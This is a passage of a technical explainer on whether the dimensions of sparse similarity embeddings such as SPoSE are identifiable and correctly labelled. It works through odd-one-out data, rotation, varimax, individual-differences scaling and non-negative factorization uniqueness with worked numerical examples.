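# Identifiability and labelling of dimensions in sparse similarity embeddings

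## How choices between objects become named dimensions

A sparse similarity embedding is a table of numbers that summarises which objects people find alike. It has one row for each object and one column for each *dimension*. Each number is a *weight* that measures how strongly the object expresses the dimension. The embedding is called "sparse" because most weights are zero or close to it. Researchers estimate the table from people's choices between objects, then inspect each column and give it a *label*, such as "animal-related" or "metallic". Psychologists use these tables to describe what people base their comparisons on, and neuroscientists look for the same dimensions in brain activity.

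Psychologists used to identify such properties by asking people to name them. In one influential study, described by Zheng, Pereira and colleagues (2019) in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, hundreds of people named 2,526 properties of 541 objects, such as "is a tool" or "heavy". Such lists show only whether a property was named, not the degree to which it applies. People also leave out much of what most objects share, and they rarely think of properties that matter only in special circumstances, such as that a tomato can be thrown. In another approach, experts choose the properties in advance for other people to rate, which limits the results to properties the experts thought of. Zheng and colleagues built the sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE) to derive the dimensions from behaviour.

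### The task and the objects

The behavioural data come from the *odd-one-out task*. A person sees three photographs side by side and clicks on the object that is least like the other two. This also identifies the most similar pair, so someone who clicks on the abacus when shown an abacus, a beetle and a bison has paired the beetle with the bison. The photographs have no captions. According to the instructions in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023), people were to focus on the object but could decide for themselves what made one the odd one out.

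The third object sets the context in which people compare the other two. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a tomato shown with milk and a table probably goes with the milk, since both are food. Shown with lipstick and a rock, it could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be used as projectiles. Over many trials each object appears in many such contexts, so different aspects of it influence people's choices.

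The objects come from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 object concepts. To build it, Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019, *THINGS*) started from a list of about 40,000 English words rated for concreteness. They kept the nouns that scored at least 4 out of 5, then went through them by hand to remove places ("garden"), people in roles ("doctor"), things that no longer exist or never did ("dinosaur", "dragon") and anything a viewer could recognise only by reading text on it. This left 3,397 words. Using WordNet, a database of word meanings, they merged synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" and listed the two meanings of "bat" separately, which gave 3,228 concepts. Finally, they showed people a picture of each concept and asked what it was. They dropped 1,374 concepts, mostly because people used a broader word or could not agree on one.

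The list's makers acknowledge that it does not cover every object that can be pictured and named. A column of the embedding can therefore capture only differences that appear among these objects, and only as shown in these photographs, since the task used one picture per concept.

The 1,854 objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets. Zheng and colleagues collected judgements on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. After removing workers who answered suspiciously fast, showed a systematic bias or left answers blank, they had 1,450,119 judgements, or roughly one for every 730 possible triplets. In *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the follow-up study, Riesenhuber (2020) calls such thin sampling a gambit. It can work only if people's choices depend on far fewer dimensions than there are objects.

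### The model

SPoSE gives every object a row of weights, none of them below zero. To get the similarity of two objects, multiply their weights column by column and add up the results. For objects i and j and a table with p dimensions, that is

Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + xᵢ₂xⱼ₂ + … + xᵢₚxⱼₚ

where xᵢ₁ is the weight of object i on dimension 1, and so on. The table of these values for all pairs of objects is the *similarity matrix*. When a person sees objects i, j and k, the model puts the probability that they pair i with j at

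Pr(i with j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

The exponential makes each term positive, and dividing by the sum over the three pairs makes the probabilities add up to one. The model uses probabilities because people disagree with one another and the same person may answer differently on another day. Zheng and colleagues pooled everyone's answers and did not try to separate these two sources of noise.

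Here are invented weights for the abacus, the beetle and the bison on two dimensions. The columns are numbered because the dimensions are named only after the model is fitted.

| Object | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bison | 2 | 0 |
| Beetle | 1 | 1 |
| Abacus | 0 | 1 |

The similarity of bison and beetle is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. For beetle and abacus it is 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and for bison and abacus it is 0. The exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. So the model predicts that about 67% of people will pair the beetle with the bison, 24% will pair it with the abacus, and 9% will pair the bison with the abacus. The weights have no upper limit, so the model can also represent choices that are close to certain. If the bison's first weight were 6 instead of 2, the probability of the beetle–bison pair would be 99%.

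In practice nobody knows the weights, and the fit has to find them. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step to make this quantity as small as possible:

− Σ log Pr(the pair that the person chose) + λ Σ (all weights in the table)

The first sum runs over the triplets in the training data and measures how badly the table predicts them. (Zheng and colleagues print this term without the minus sign, which must be a slip, since they minimise the whole expression.) In the example, a person who pairs the beetle with the bison adds −log 0.67, or about 0.41. A person who pairs the beetle with the abacus adds 1.41, because the model gave that choice a lower probability. The second sum is an *L1 penalty*, which is proportional to the total of the weights. The weights in the three rows above total 5, so they add 5λ. A larger λ penalises weight more heavily. Zheng and colleagues chose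 the value that gave the best predictions for a tenth of the triplets, which they had held back from the fit.

The fit therefore keeps a weight above zero only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty on it. Zheng and colleagues began with 90 columns, and by the end of the fit many had shrunk almost to zero. They removed those and kept the other 49. The typical object has weight on 14 of these dimensions, and the number ranges from 3 to 29 across objects.

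Zheng and colleagues added the two constraints so that a person could read the columns; neither follows from the task. If no weight can be negative, a weight can stand for the degree to which some aspect of an object is present and affects people's choices. With negative weights, two objects that both had −2 on an "animal" dimension would gain 4 points of similarity, so a hammer and a teapot would count as alike because neither is an animal. The reason for sparsity comes from older property lists, where each object has only a small share of all the properties people name. Both constraints are reasonable assumptions about how people think of objects, but they help determine which table the fit produces.

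### From a column to a name

To interpret a finished dimension, researchers sort all the objects by their weight on it and look at those with the highest weights. Zheng and colleagues show the top four photographs for each dimension. The top objects are animals in one dimension, metal objects in another, wooden objects in a third, and red objects in a fourth.

They also tried to describe the columns using a published list of 5,929 properties that people had named for 638 objects. They fitted a regression to predict each column from these properties. The most useful properties for predicting the animal column were ones to do with being an animal, and the strongest for the red column was "is red". The median correlation between a column and its prediction was 0.58. This is good evidence that the columns are related to properties people recognise, but for the typical column, the listed properties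 account for only about a third of the variation in the weights.

A dimension is easy to name when all its top objects have one obvious thing in common, but often they have several. Suppose that in the invented table the objects with the most weight on dimension 2 are the abacus, a die, a thimble and a button, with the beetle some way below. The dimension could be named "small", "hard" or "fits in the hand". The formulas don't help us choose between these names because they don't include labels, so renaming every column would leave the model's predictions unchanged.

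The published labels come from this kind of inspection. When Hebart and colleagues refitted the model in 2023 to a larger set of 4.70 million judgements, they got 66 dimensions, and one author named them all by eye. The same author had named the earlier 49, and those names mostly agreed with the ones participants gave in a separate experiment. The refit also showed that a single name can cover a mixture of properties, because some of the new dimensions were pieces of older, mixed ones. Hebart and colleagues give the example of a dimension that had combined being a plant with being green.

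### How well the table predicts choices

Judging the model requires knowing how well any model could do. To estimate this, Zheng and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 new triplets. After quality control, 614 triplets still had at least 20 answers. On average, 67.3% of people gave the most popular answer to each of these triplets. This is the ceiling on accuracy, because a model has to commit to one answer per triplet and can do no better than always choosing the most popular one.

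SPoSE predicted the choice correctly 63.7% of the time, which is about nine tenths of the way from guessing (33.3%) to the ceiling. Zheng and colleagues also tested embeddings derived from text, in which words that occur in similar contexts get similar rows. The best of these was correct 49.3% of the time.

The ceiling is an estimate, and probably a little high, because it counts whichever answer was most common in a small sample. It also applies only to models that make the same prediction for everyone. In the 2023 data, people who saw the same triplet twice in one session made the same choice about 86% of the time. Some of this consistency may be due to memory, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later. But it suggests that a fair part of the disagreement is between people, which a single table for everyone cannot capture.

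A second test used 48 objects, each from a different category, for which Zheng and colleagues had collected answers to every possible triplet. They refitted the model without any triplet that contained two of the 48, so its training data never compared these objects with each other. Its predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with those calculated from people's choices.

These strong results concern the similarities. The model predicts choices only from the products of rows, so a different set of columns that gave the same products would score exactly as well. This is fine for some purposes. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), for example, uses a SPoSE embedding as a "ground-truth" human semantic space for comparison with language models, and a comparison of overall similarities needs only the products. The claim that people judge objects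 by how metallic they are, however, is about one particular column and its name.

### Two questions about a named dimension

A dimension, or column of the embedding, is *identifiable* if the data and the model's constraints fix it, so that no other set of columns would fit equally well, apart from the same columns in a different order. The main threat to identifiability is a *rotation*, a change of axes that alters the columns but leaves every similarity the same. If the model allows one, a column such as "metallic" is only one of many that the data support equally.

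The claim about the name is right if the word describes what gives objects high or low weights in that column.

Whether a dimension is identifiable and whether its label is correct are separate questions. Every fit might return the same column with forks, keys and padlocks at the top, but "metallic" would still be the wrong name if people had grouped these objects because they are grey and shiny. "Animal-related" might describe a column accurately even though another table that predicts people's choices equally well has no such column and spreads the animals over two others.

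In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) present SRF, a newer method that works from the similarity matrix and keeps the weights non-negative. They warn that if a researcher asks for more dimensions than the data support, the extra ones can fit noise and still look meaningful when inspected.

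## What similarity choices cannot determine

Suppose we knew the exact probability of each choice for every possible triplet, the choice model were exactly right, and weights could take any sign. Many different tables would still predict every choice equally well.

### The level of similarity and the missing diagonal

The model makes the probability of a pair proportional to the exponential of its similarity. If we divide the probabilities of two pairs from the same triplet and take the logarithm, we get the difference between their similarities:

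log [Pr(i with j) / Pr(i with k)] = Sᵢⱼ − Sᵢₖ

Two pairs with no object in common never appear in the same triplet, but we can still find the difference between their similarities by adding two differences between pairs that do share an object, since Sᵢⱼ − Sₖₗ = (Sᵢⱼ − Sᵢₖ) + (Sᵢₖ − Sₖₗ). So unlimited choices determine every difference between similarities, but not their overall level. In the example of the bison, beetle and abacus, similarities of 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and similarities of 7, 6 and 5 would give the same probabilities.

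Similarity choices cannot reveal a dimension on which all objects have equal weight. If all 1,854 objects had a weight of 3 on "solid thing", the similarity of every pair would rise by 9 and no choice would change.

The task also never compares an object with itself. An object's similarity to itself is the sum of its squared weights, and these values form the diagonal of the similarity matrix. No choice depends on them, so a dimension on which only one object has weight also cannot be detected. With few objects, the missing diagonal can even make it impossible to tell which object has the highest weight on a dimension. The bison had a weight of 2 on dimension 1 and the beetle had 1. Swapping these weights and leaving dimension 2 unchanged keeps the three similarities at 2, 1 and 0, but makes the beetle the best example of dimension 1.

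Adding objects to the table helps rule out such swaps. If a cow is added with a weight of 1 on dimension 1 only, its similarity in the original table is 2 to the bison and 1 to the beetle. The swap would reverse these similarities, which would change people's choices. Each new object adds one unknown weight per dimension but a new similarity to every object already in the table. With 1,854 objects and 49 dimensions, there are 90,846 weights and 1,717,731 pairs, so if the number of dimensions is that small, the pairwise similarities will in general determine the diagonal as well.

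Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, proved a result of this kind for a related model. There a person judges which of two objects is closer to a third, and the choice depends on the difference between two squared distances. Again the choices leave one added constant open. But if the number of objects exceeds the number of dimensions by more than two, only one value of the constant is compatible with points in a space that small. To find it, subtract the average from all the distances between different objects and take the second-largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. The proof requires knowing exactly how distances translate into probabilities. It also doesn't carry over directly to SPoSE, which uses products. (Zheng and colleagues tried distances too, and found that they did slightly worse.)

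In both models, the assumption of few dimensions determines what the similarity choices leave open. A method that starts from a similarity matrix may need the missing values supplied. For example, SRF treats the diagonal as observed, as Mahner and colleagues state, although no odd-one-out trial measures it.

### Rotation

Suppose now that we know the whole similarity matrix, including the diagonal. Write X for an embedding with r columns, and Xᵀ for the same table turned on its side. The similarity matrix is then S = XXᵀ. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix, which means a square table of numbers whose columns have length one and stand at right angles to each other. For such a matrix QQᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. Replacing X by XQ gives

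(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

Rotating a table of weights can change every weight without changing any similarity. Conversely, if two tables with the same number of columns give the same full similarity matrix, one is a rotation of the other.

In an invented example, rotating an "animal" and a "tool" dimension by 45 degrees produces two mixtures. Mixture 1 is animal plus tool, divided by √2, and Mixture 2 is tool minus animal, divided by √2.

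| Object | Animal | Tool | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bison | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Horse | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| Hammer | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Abacus | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the original columns, the similarity of horse and hammer is 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. In the mixtures it is 2.12 × 1.41 − 0.71 × 1.41, which is 3 − 1 = 2 before rounding. The other pairs also have the same similarity in both tables. Both tables therefore predict that, of people shown the bison, the horse and the hammer, 87% will pair the bison with the horse, 12% the horse with the hammer, and just under 2% the bison with the hammer.

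The columns look quite different, though. Someone sorting the objects by Mixture 1 would find the horse first, the bison and the hammer tied for second, and the abacus last, and might well call the dimension "heavy" or "found on a farm". SPoSE could not return this particular table, because it contains negative weights.

Q has r² entries. Each of its r columns must have length one, which gives r equations, and each pair of columns must be at right angles, which gives another r(r−1)/2. That leaves r(r−1)/2 numbers free to vary, or one angle for each pair of dimensions. A table with two dimensions has one free angle. Without their constraints, the 49-dimensional SPoSE embedding would have 1,176 free angles and the 66-dimensional one would have 2,145.

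Predictive accuracy cannot distinguish between these axes, because every rotation would score the same, however many triplets were collected. Predicting some other measurement from all the columns by ordinary linear regression would not help either, since a weighted sum of the rotated columns can reproduce any weighted sum of the original ones. Accuracy doesn't separate embeddings very sharply even when they are not rotations of each other. Mahner and colleagues predicted 63.97% of held-out choices with a 35-dimensional SRF embedding, compared with 64.12% for the 66-dimensional SPoSE embedding.

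Zheng and colleagues point out that earlier methods for similarity comparisons had no sparsity or positivity constraints, and that the researchers who developed them did not aim to interpret the columns. Jain and colleagues likewise aim to recover the points only up to a rotation and a shift of the whole configuration.

### Simple structure and the box problem

Psychologists who wanted to interpret the columns encountered the rotation problem in the 1930s, when they used factor analysis to summarise people's scores on many tests with a few underlying factors, such as verbal ability. Rotating the factors does not change how well they fit the scores. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, quote the statistician Cosma Shalizi on the usual objection: if we can rotate factors without consequences, "how on Earth can we interpret them?"

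Louis Leon Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation with the most zeros, a pattern he called *simple structure*. In the table above, the animal and tool columns contain three zeros and the mixtures contain none, so by his rule we would choose animal and tool. Gorsuch writes in *Basic Factor Models* that Thurstone wanted factors that made psychological sense, and hoped that a test would keep the same pattern of factors when it was moved to another set of tests with the same factors in common. Gorsuch nonetheless calls choosing this principle "mathematically arbitrary".

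Thurstone could not prove that a table has only one simple structure, but in 1947 he listed five criteria that he thought were probably sufficient. Every row should have at least one zero, and every column should have at least as many zeros as there are columns, in rows that are sufficiently different from each other. For any two columns, several rows should have a zero in one but not the other, few rows should have weight in both, and, if the table has more than three or four columns, a large share of rows should have zeros in both. If we plot one such column against another, most points lie near the origin or along two streaks radiating from it. Checking every pair of 49 dimensions would take 1,176 plots, which is also the number of free angles. Thurstone wrote that he never tried to interpret a result before looking at the plots.

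He also tested the idea on a problem with a known answer. He took 20 boxes and calculated 20 variables from their length, width and height (x, y and z), such as x², log x, x² + y² and 2x + 2y. Factor analysis gave three factors, which matched length, width and height only after he rotated them to simple structure.

The box problem offers limited reassurance because its result depended on the variables Thurstone chose, many of which depended on only one or two of the three measurements. If he had mostly used functions of x + y and functions of x − y, the same rule would have favoured those two axes instead. Critics of simple structure made the general objection that a suitable choice of tests can produce it for any set of factors. An odd-one-out embedding has the same weakness, because the choice of objects affects where the zeros fall.

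Later work on the problem also shows that the solution depends heavily on the exact rotation rule. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, uses a version with 26 variables to show that standard rotation methods can do poorly when many variables depend on several factors. Jennrich and Trendafilov (2005), in *Independent component analysis as a rotation method*, looked for statistically independent axes and reached what their subtitle calls "a very different solution".

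### When varimax can find the true axes

Thurstone rotated by hand and judged the plots by eye. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, replaced this with a formula that a computer can maximise. For a table with n objects it is

V = Σ over columns f of [ (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢf⁴ − ((1/n) Σᵢ xᵢf²)² ]

The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared weights in a column. It is high when a few weights are large and the rest are near zero. In the example, the animal and tool columns score 6.25 and the mixtures score 2.63. But the maximum, about 6.64, is at a rotation about 9 degrees from the animal and tool axes, because the horse has weight on both and is one of only four objects.

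Varimax can find the axes of sparse factors, though the standard view was long that it makes factors easier to read but cannot show that they are the right ones. Rohe and Zeng trace that view to a 1956 result by Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin, who showed that all rotations fit equally well if the factors follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A plot of two independent Gaussian factors with the same spread is a round cloud, which looks the same however we turn it. Among independent variables, only Gaussian ones have this property, by a theorem that goes back to James Clerk Maxwell in 1860. With any other distribution, the cloud looks different when turned, so its shape carries information about the axes. If the factors are sparse, the cloud has arms, which are Thurstone's streaks, and varimax turns them to line up with the axes.

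The paper makes this precise under four conditions:

- The rows are independent draws from the same distribution.
- Within a row, the factors are independent of each other.
- Every factor has a variance of one. (This is only a choice of scale.)
- Every factor is *leptokurtic*, roughly meaning that it has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Formally, the average fourth power of its deviations from the mean is more than three times the square of its variance.

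If these conditions hold and the distribution is known exactly, the rotation that maximises the expected varimax score recovers the true factors, except for their order and signs. Rohe and Zeng also prove a version for large, noisy tables, with some further conditions on the noise. As the table grows, principal component analysis (which finds the space the factors span) followed by varimax converges on the true values in every row.

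Sparsity is relevant to the fourth condition. Any variable with finite fourth moments that is zero with probability above 5/6, but not always zero, is leptokurtic. This threshold is sufficient but not necessary. A binary property is leptokurtic if fewer than about 21% of objects have it, and gamma distributions are leptokurtic with no exact zeros.

Even with this result, every rotation gives the same similarities. Singling one out depends on the assumption that the true factors are independent and heavy-tailed. If that assumption is wrong, varimax will still return a set of axes, but they may not match the true factors.

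Object dimensions may not meet these conditions. The typical object in the 49-dimensional embedding has weight on 14 dimensions, so about 71% of its weights are zero. That is below 5/6, though the columns could still be leptokurtic if a few objects have very high weights. Independence is harder to defend. Animals are seldom made of metal, so an object's weight on an animal dimension helps predict its weight on a metallic one. Rohe and Zeng note that independence also fails if each item belongs to exactly one group, a case they can handle by not centring the data. But object dimensions are neither fully exclusive nor fully independent. Their theorem for noisy data also assumes a table with independent entries, such as words in documents, whereas each odd-one-out choice involves three similarities.

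The number of dimensions may matter too. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines when varimax works as the number of factors grows or their distributions come closer to Gaussian, but does not establish exactly when it stops working. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) finds the axes one at a time instead of together, but still assumes independent, leptokurtic factors.

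A narrow set of objects can undermine sparsity in practice. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* reports nine dimensions from an analysis of wood samples with VICE (variational interpretable concept embeddings), a method related to SPoSE that makes different assumptions about the weights. One dimension seemed to represent stripes, but most were easier to interpret as weighted combinations of several intuitive properties. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that there were few samples and they were very similar. In a varied collection, almost all objects have weights near zero on any given property, but enough have high weights for the property to emerge as a dimension.

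### Using differences between people

Simple structure and varimax both choose axes by the pattern of weights. Individual-differences scaling (INDSCAL) gets them from additional data. Its assumption is that everyone uses the same dimensions but gives them different importance. J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang made the model widely known in 1970. C. B. Horan had proposed it earlier, as Willem Heiser explains in a 2016 commentary for the Psychometric Society. In terms of products, the similarity of objects j and k for person p is

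Sₚⱼₖ = wₚ₁xⱼ₁xₖ₁ + wₚ₂xⱼ₂xₖ₂ + …

where wₚ₁ is the importance of dimension 1 to that person.

If a person gives "animal" an importance of 2 and "tool" an importance of 1, the similarity of bison and horse is 8, that of horse and hammer is 2, and that of bison and hammer is 0. No choice of importances for the two mixtures gives all three numbers. Matching the 8 and the 2 requires an importance of 5/3 for Mixture 1 and 3 for Mixture 2, but the similarity of bison and hammer is then −2.67 instead of 0. The mixtures can give the same similarities as the original columns only when "animal" and "tool" are equally important.

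One person's data would not fix the axes, because we could rotate that person's stretched table like any other. The axes become fixed when, for every pair of dimensions, some people differ in the relative importance they give to the two. *Bayesian Mixed Multidimensional Scaling for Auditory Processing* (2022) explains that each person's importances form a diagonal matrix, and that a rotation would put nonzero numbers off the diagonal, where the model requires zeros. The order and signs of the dimensions remain undetermined, and so does the position of the origin if the model uses distances. Slides from the Psychometric Society (2016) trace the idea to Raymond Cattell's 1944 principle of "parallel proportional profiles", which Richard Harshman later developed. The principle is that a real factor should reappear under new conditions with all its weights scaled up or down together.

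This argument assumes that people differ only in how much importance they give each dimension. If each person instead needed a free linear transformation of the dimensions, that transformation could absorb any rotation, and the axes would again be undetermined. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) compared the two possibilities on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. In a dataset of odd-one-out judgements of faces, estimating a person's importances from 20 triplets raised accuracy on that person's other triplets from 58.8% to 65.0%, and also allowing a free transformation added almost nothing. For ratings of artworks, however, the free transformation predicted better, and 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population on the contrast between abstract and figurative art. None of the ten datasets covers similarity judgements of everyday objects,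 so the assumption remains untested for THINGS.

Averaging across people can destroy the information that INDSCAL needs. If one person gives "animal" an importance of 2 and "tool" an importance of 1, and a second person does the reverse, the average importance is 1.5 for both, and the mixtures of the two dimensions reproduce the average similarities perfectly. SPoSE pools everyone's answers and has no weights for individual people, so only its constraints on the objects' weights can fix its axes.

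## When non-negativity fixes the axes

SPoSE and SRF both forbid negative weights. This rules out many rotations of the table. If the objects are varied enough, it rules out all of them, leaving only the order of the columns undetermined.

Much of the confidence in non-negativity comes from a 1999 *Nature* paper by Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung, who factorised photographs of faces into non-negative parts and got columns that looked like noses, ears and eyes. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reviews later work on when such a factorisation is unique. Most of that work concerns a more general problem, in which a data matrix is the product of two different non-negative tables, and one table can compensate for any invertible mixing of the other's columns. A similarity matrix is the product of one table and its own transpose, so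 only rotations have to be ruled out. Any uniqueness theorem for two tables therefore also covers similarity matrices.

### Turning a corner in two dimensions

Each object can be drawn as an arrow whose horizontal part is its weight on "animal" and whose vertical part is its weight on "tool". If no weight is negative, all the arrows lie in the right-angled corner between the two axes. Rotating the axes turns this corner but leaves the arrows where they are. The new weights are non-negative as long as every arrow is still inside the corner.

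Suppose all the objects lie between 20 and 65 degrees from the animal axis. Their arrows span 45 degrees and the corner spans 90, so the axes can turn through a range of 45 degrees without any weight going negative. Here are three invented objects with the original axes and with the axes at each end of that range.

| Object | Animal | Tool | Axis 1, turned 20° anticlockwise | Axis 2, turned 20° anticlockwise | Axis 1, turned 25° clockwise | Axis 2, turned 25° clockwise |
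|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sled dog | 1.88 | 0.68 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Saddle | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.88 |
| Horseshoe | 0.85 | 1.81 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

All three versions give the same similarities, for example 2.83 for the sled dog and the horseshoe, but the sled dog's weights differ greatly between them. After the anticlockwise turn it has no weight on the second axis, and after the clockwise turn it has equal weight on the first and second axes.

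If we now add a bison with weight only on "animal" and a hammer with weight only on "tool", their arrows lie along the axes, so even a small turn of the axes makes a weight negative. For example, a one-degree turn can give a bison with a weight of 2 on "animal" a weight of −0.03 on the other axis. We can still swap the axes, but that only changes the order of the columns.

The axes can turn by 90 degrees minus the span of the arrows, so they can be nearly fixed without being strictly unique. With a span of 88 degrees, for example, they can turn by only two degrees, which would hardly affect anyone's choice of label.

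### One pure object for each dimension

The bison and the hammer satisfy *separability*, which requires every dimension to have at least one object with weight on it alone. Separability fixes the axes for any number of dimensions, and the proof is short.

Suppose X is separable and XQ is another non-negative table with the same similarities, where Q is a rotation. Take an object with a weight of 2 on dimension 1 and zero on the others. Its row in XQ is twice the first row of Q, so the first row of Q has no negative entries. The same argument applies to the other rows, so Q has no negative entries.

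The columns of Q are orthogonal, so if we multiply any two of them row by row, the products add up to zero. None of the products is negative, so each must be zero, and no row of Q can have positive entries in two columns. But each of the r columns needs at least one positive entry, and there are only r rows. Every row and every column therefore has exactly one positive entry, which equals 1 because the columns have length one. This makes Q a *permutation*, which only reorders the dimensions.

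In satellite imaging, the equivalent of a pure object is a pixel that shows a single material, and in text analysis it is a word that belongs to only one topic. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, consider separability restrictive and easy to violate in practice. It is a demanding assumption for photographs of everyday things. An apple, for example, is food, but it is also red, round and part of a plant.

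### The sufficiently scattered condition

With three or more dimensions, the axes can be unique even if no object is pure. The *sufficiently scattered condition* is a weaker requirement that still guarantees it. The definition uses a cone, which consists of all rows of weights x for which

x₁ + x₂ + … + xᵣ ≥ √(r − 1) × √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xᵣ²)

This is a round cone with its tip at zero, centred on the line where all weights are equal. It is the widest such cone that fits in the corner, and it touches every wall, where a wall is the set of points with a zero on a given dimension.

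In the version that Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, use, a table meets the condition if two things hold:

- **The objects surround the cone.** We can produce every point in the cone by multiplying the objects' rows by non-negative numbers and adding them up.
- **There is no tie.** Take any direction of length one whose entries add up to exactly 1. If no object has a negative weight on it, it must be one of the existing axes.

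In two dimensions the cone extends 45 degrees to each side of the centre line and fills the corner. The objects can surround it only if at least one lies on each axis, so the condition is the same as separability. In three dimensions the cone extends only 35 degrees from the centre line, while the axes are 55 degrees away. In 49 dimensions the angles are about 8 and 82 degrees. Because of this gap, in three or more dimensions no object has to lie on an axis, but every wall must still have some objects on it.

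In an invented example with three dimensions, no object has weight on only one dimension, and every object has twice as much weight on one dimension as on another.

| Object | Animal | Food | Tool | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Roast chicken | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sled dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Horseshoe | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
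| Tea bag | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Corkscrew | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The new columns are a rotation of the old ones. Each new weight is 2 minus the old weight, and every similarity is unchanged. The similarity of lobster and roast chicken, for instance, is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 in the old columns and 2 × 2 = 4 in the new ones. The new columns are just as easy to name. The tea bag and the corkscrew have the highest weights in the first, which could be called "found in a kitchen". The sled dog and the horseshoe have the highest in the second ("working animals"), and the lobster and the roast chicken in the third ("meat"). Both tables have the same total weight, so SPoSE's L1 penalty would be the same for both.

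These objects only just surround the cone, and a second corner fits around them equally well. If we change every 2 in the original table to a 3, the second corner no longer fits, because the same rotation would give the lobster a weight of −0.33 on the first new dimension. The original axes are then unique, although there is still no pure object. In this arrangement, the axes are unique only if the larger weight is more than twice the smaller one.

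*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) gives an example with six items and four all-or-nothing properties, in which each item has a different pair of properties. If we replace every property with its opposite, each item still has two, and all the similarities stay the same. So even when half the entries in a table are zeros, similarities may not show whether a column stands for a property or its absence.

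Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami proved the uniqueness theorem in *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2014). If a non-negative table X is sufficiently scattered, every other non-negative table with the same number of columns and the same similarity matrix has the columns of X in some order. For similarity matrices, the proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose XQ is another such table, and let q be a column of Q, which is one of the new axes. No object has a negative weight on q. Since the objects surround the cone, no point in the cone has a negative weight on q either.
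2. A direction of length one has this property only if its entries add up to at least 1.
3. Q is a rotation, so it preserves the length of the row (1, 1, …, 1). This means that if we add up the entries of each new axis and square the r sums, the squares total r. As no sum is below 1, each must be exactly 1.
4. Because there is no tie, the only directions of this kind are the existing axes. So Q is a permutation.

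The theorem assumes that the whole similarity matrix is known, including the diagonal, which odd-one-out trials never measure. It also applies only to the best-fitting table, and a fitting procedure may stop at a worse one.

### When only some dimensions are unique

Non-negativity can fix one column and leave others free. Suppose a bison has a weight of 2 on "animal" and zero on "food" and "tool". All the other objects are kitchen items with no animal weight, and they lie between 20 and 65 degrees in the plane of "food" and "tool". The animal column is then fixed, but the other two axes can rotate within a 45-degree range.

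Gillis and Rajkó prove a general result of this kind. In terms of a similarity matrix, a dimension is unique if an object has weight only on that dimension and if, among the objects with no weight on it, no other dimension's column is a weighted sum of the remaining columns.

The bison is an example of why this works. Its similarity to any object is twice that object's animal weight, so its row of the similarity matrix is the animal column doubled. Any other non-negative table that gives the same similarities must also produce this row by adding its columns in non-negative amounts. None of the columns in the sum can have weight on a non-animal, because there are no negative values to cancel it. If the non-animals are varied enough, only one column can be zero for all of them, so that column must be the animal column. Gillis and Rajkó also show how to apply such results in sequence to establish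 more columns, and they provide an algorithm for this.

They also prove that a column can be unique only if the objects with weight on it do not include all the objects with weight on any other column. Their proof is for two tables, but a small rotation gives the same result for similarities. If every object with weight on "bird" also has weight on "animal", we can subtract a little of the bird column from the animal column and add a little of the animal column to the bird column without making any weight negative.

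Suppose a bison has weights of 2 on "animal" and 0 on "bird", and a sparrow has weights of 2 and 1. If we rotate the axes as far as we can while keeping every weight non-negative, the bison's weights become 0.89 and 1.79, and the sparrow's become 0 and 2.24. The first column then describes animals that are *not* birds, and the second describes animals in general. An object with bird weight but no animal weight, perhaps a birdhouse, would block this rotation because its first weight would become negative.

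This matters for object embeddings because everyday categories are often nested. Non-negativity alone can't determine whether people use "animal" and "bird" or "animal" and "animal other than a bird", unless the collection includes the right exceptions.

### What noise does to uniqueness

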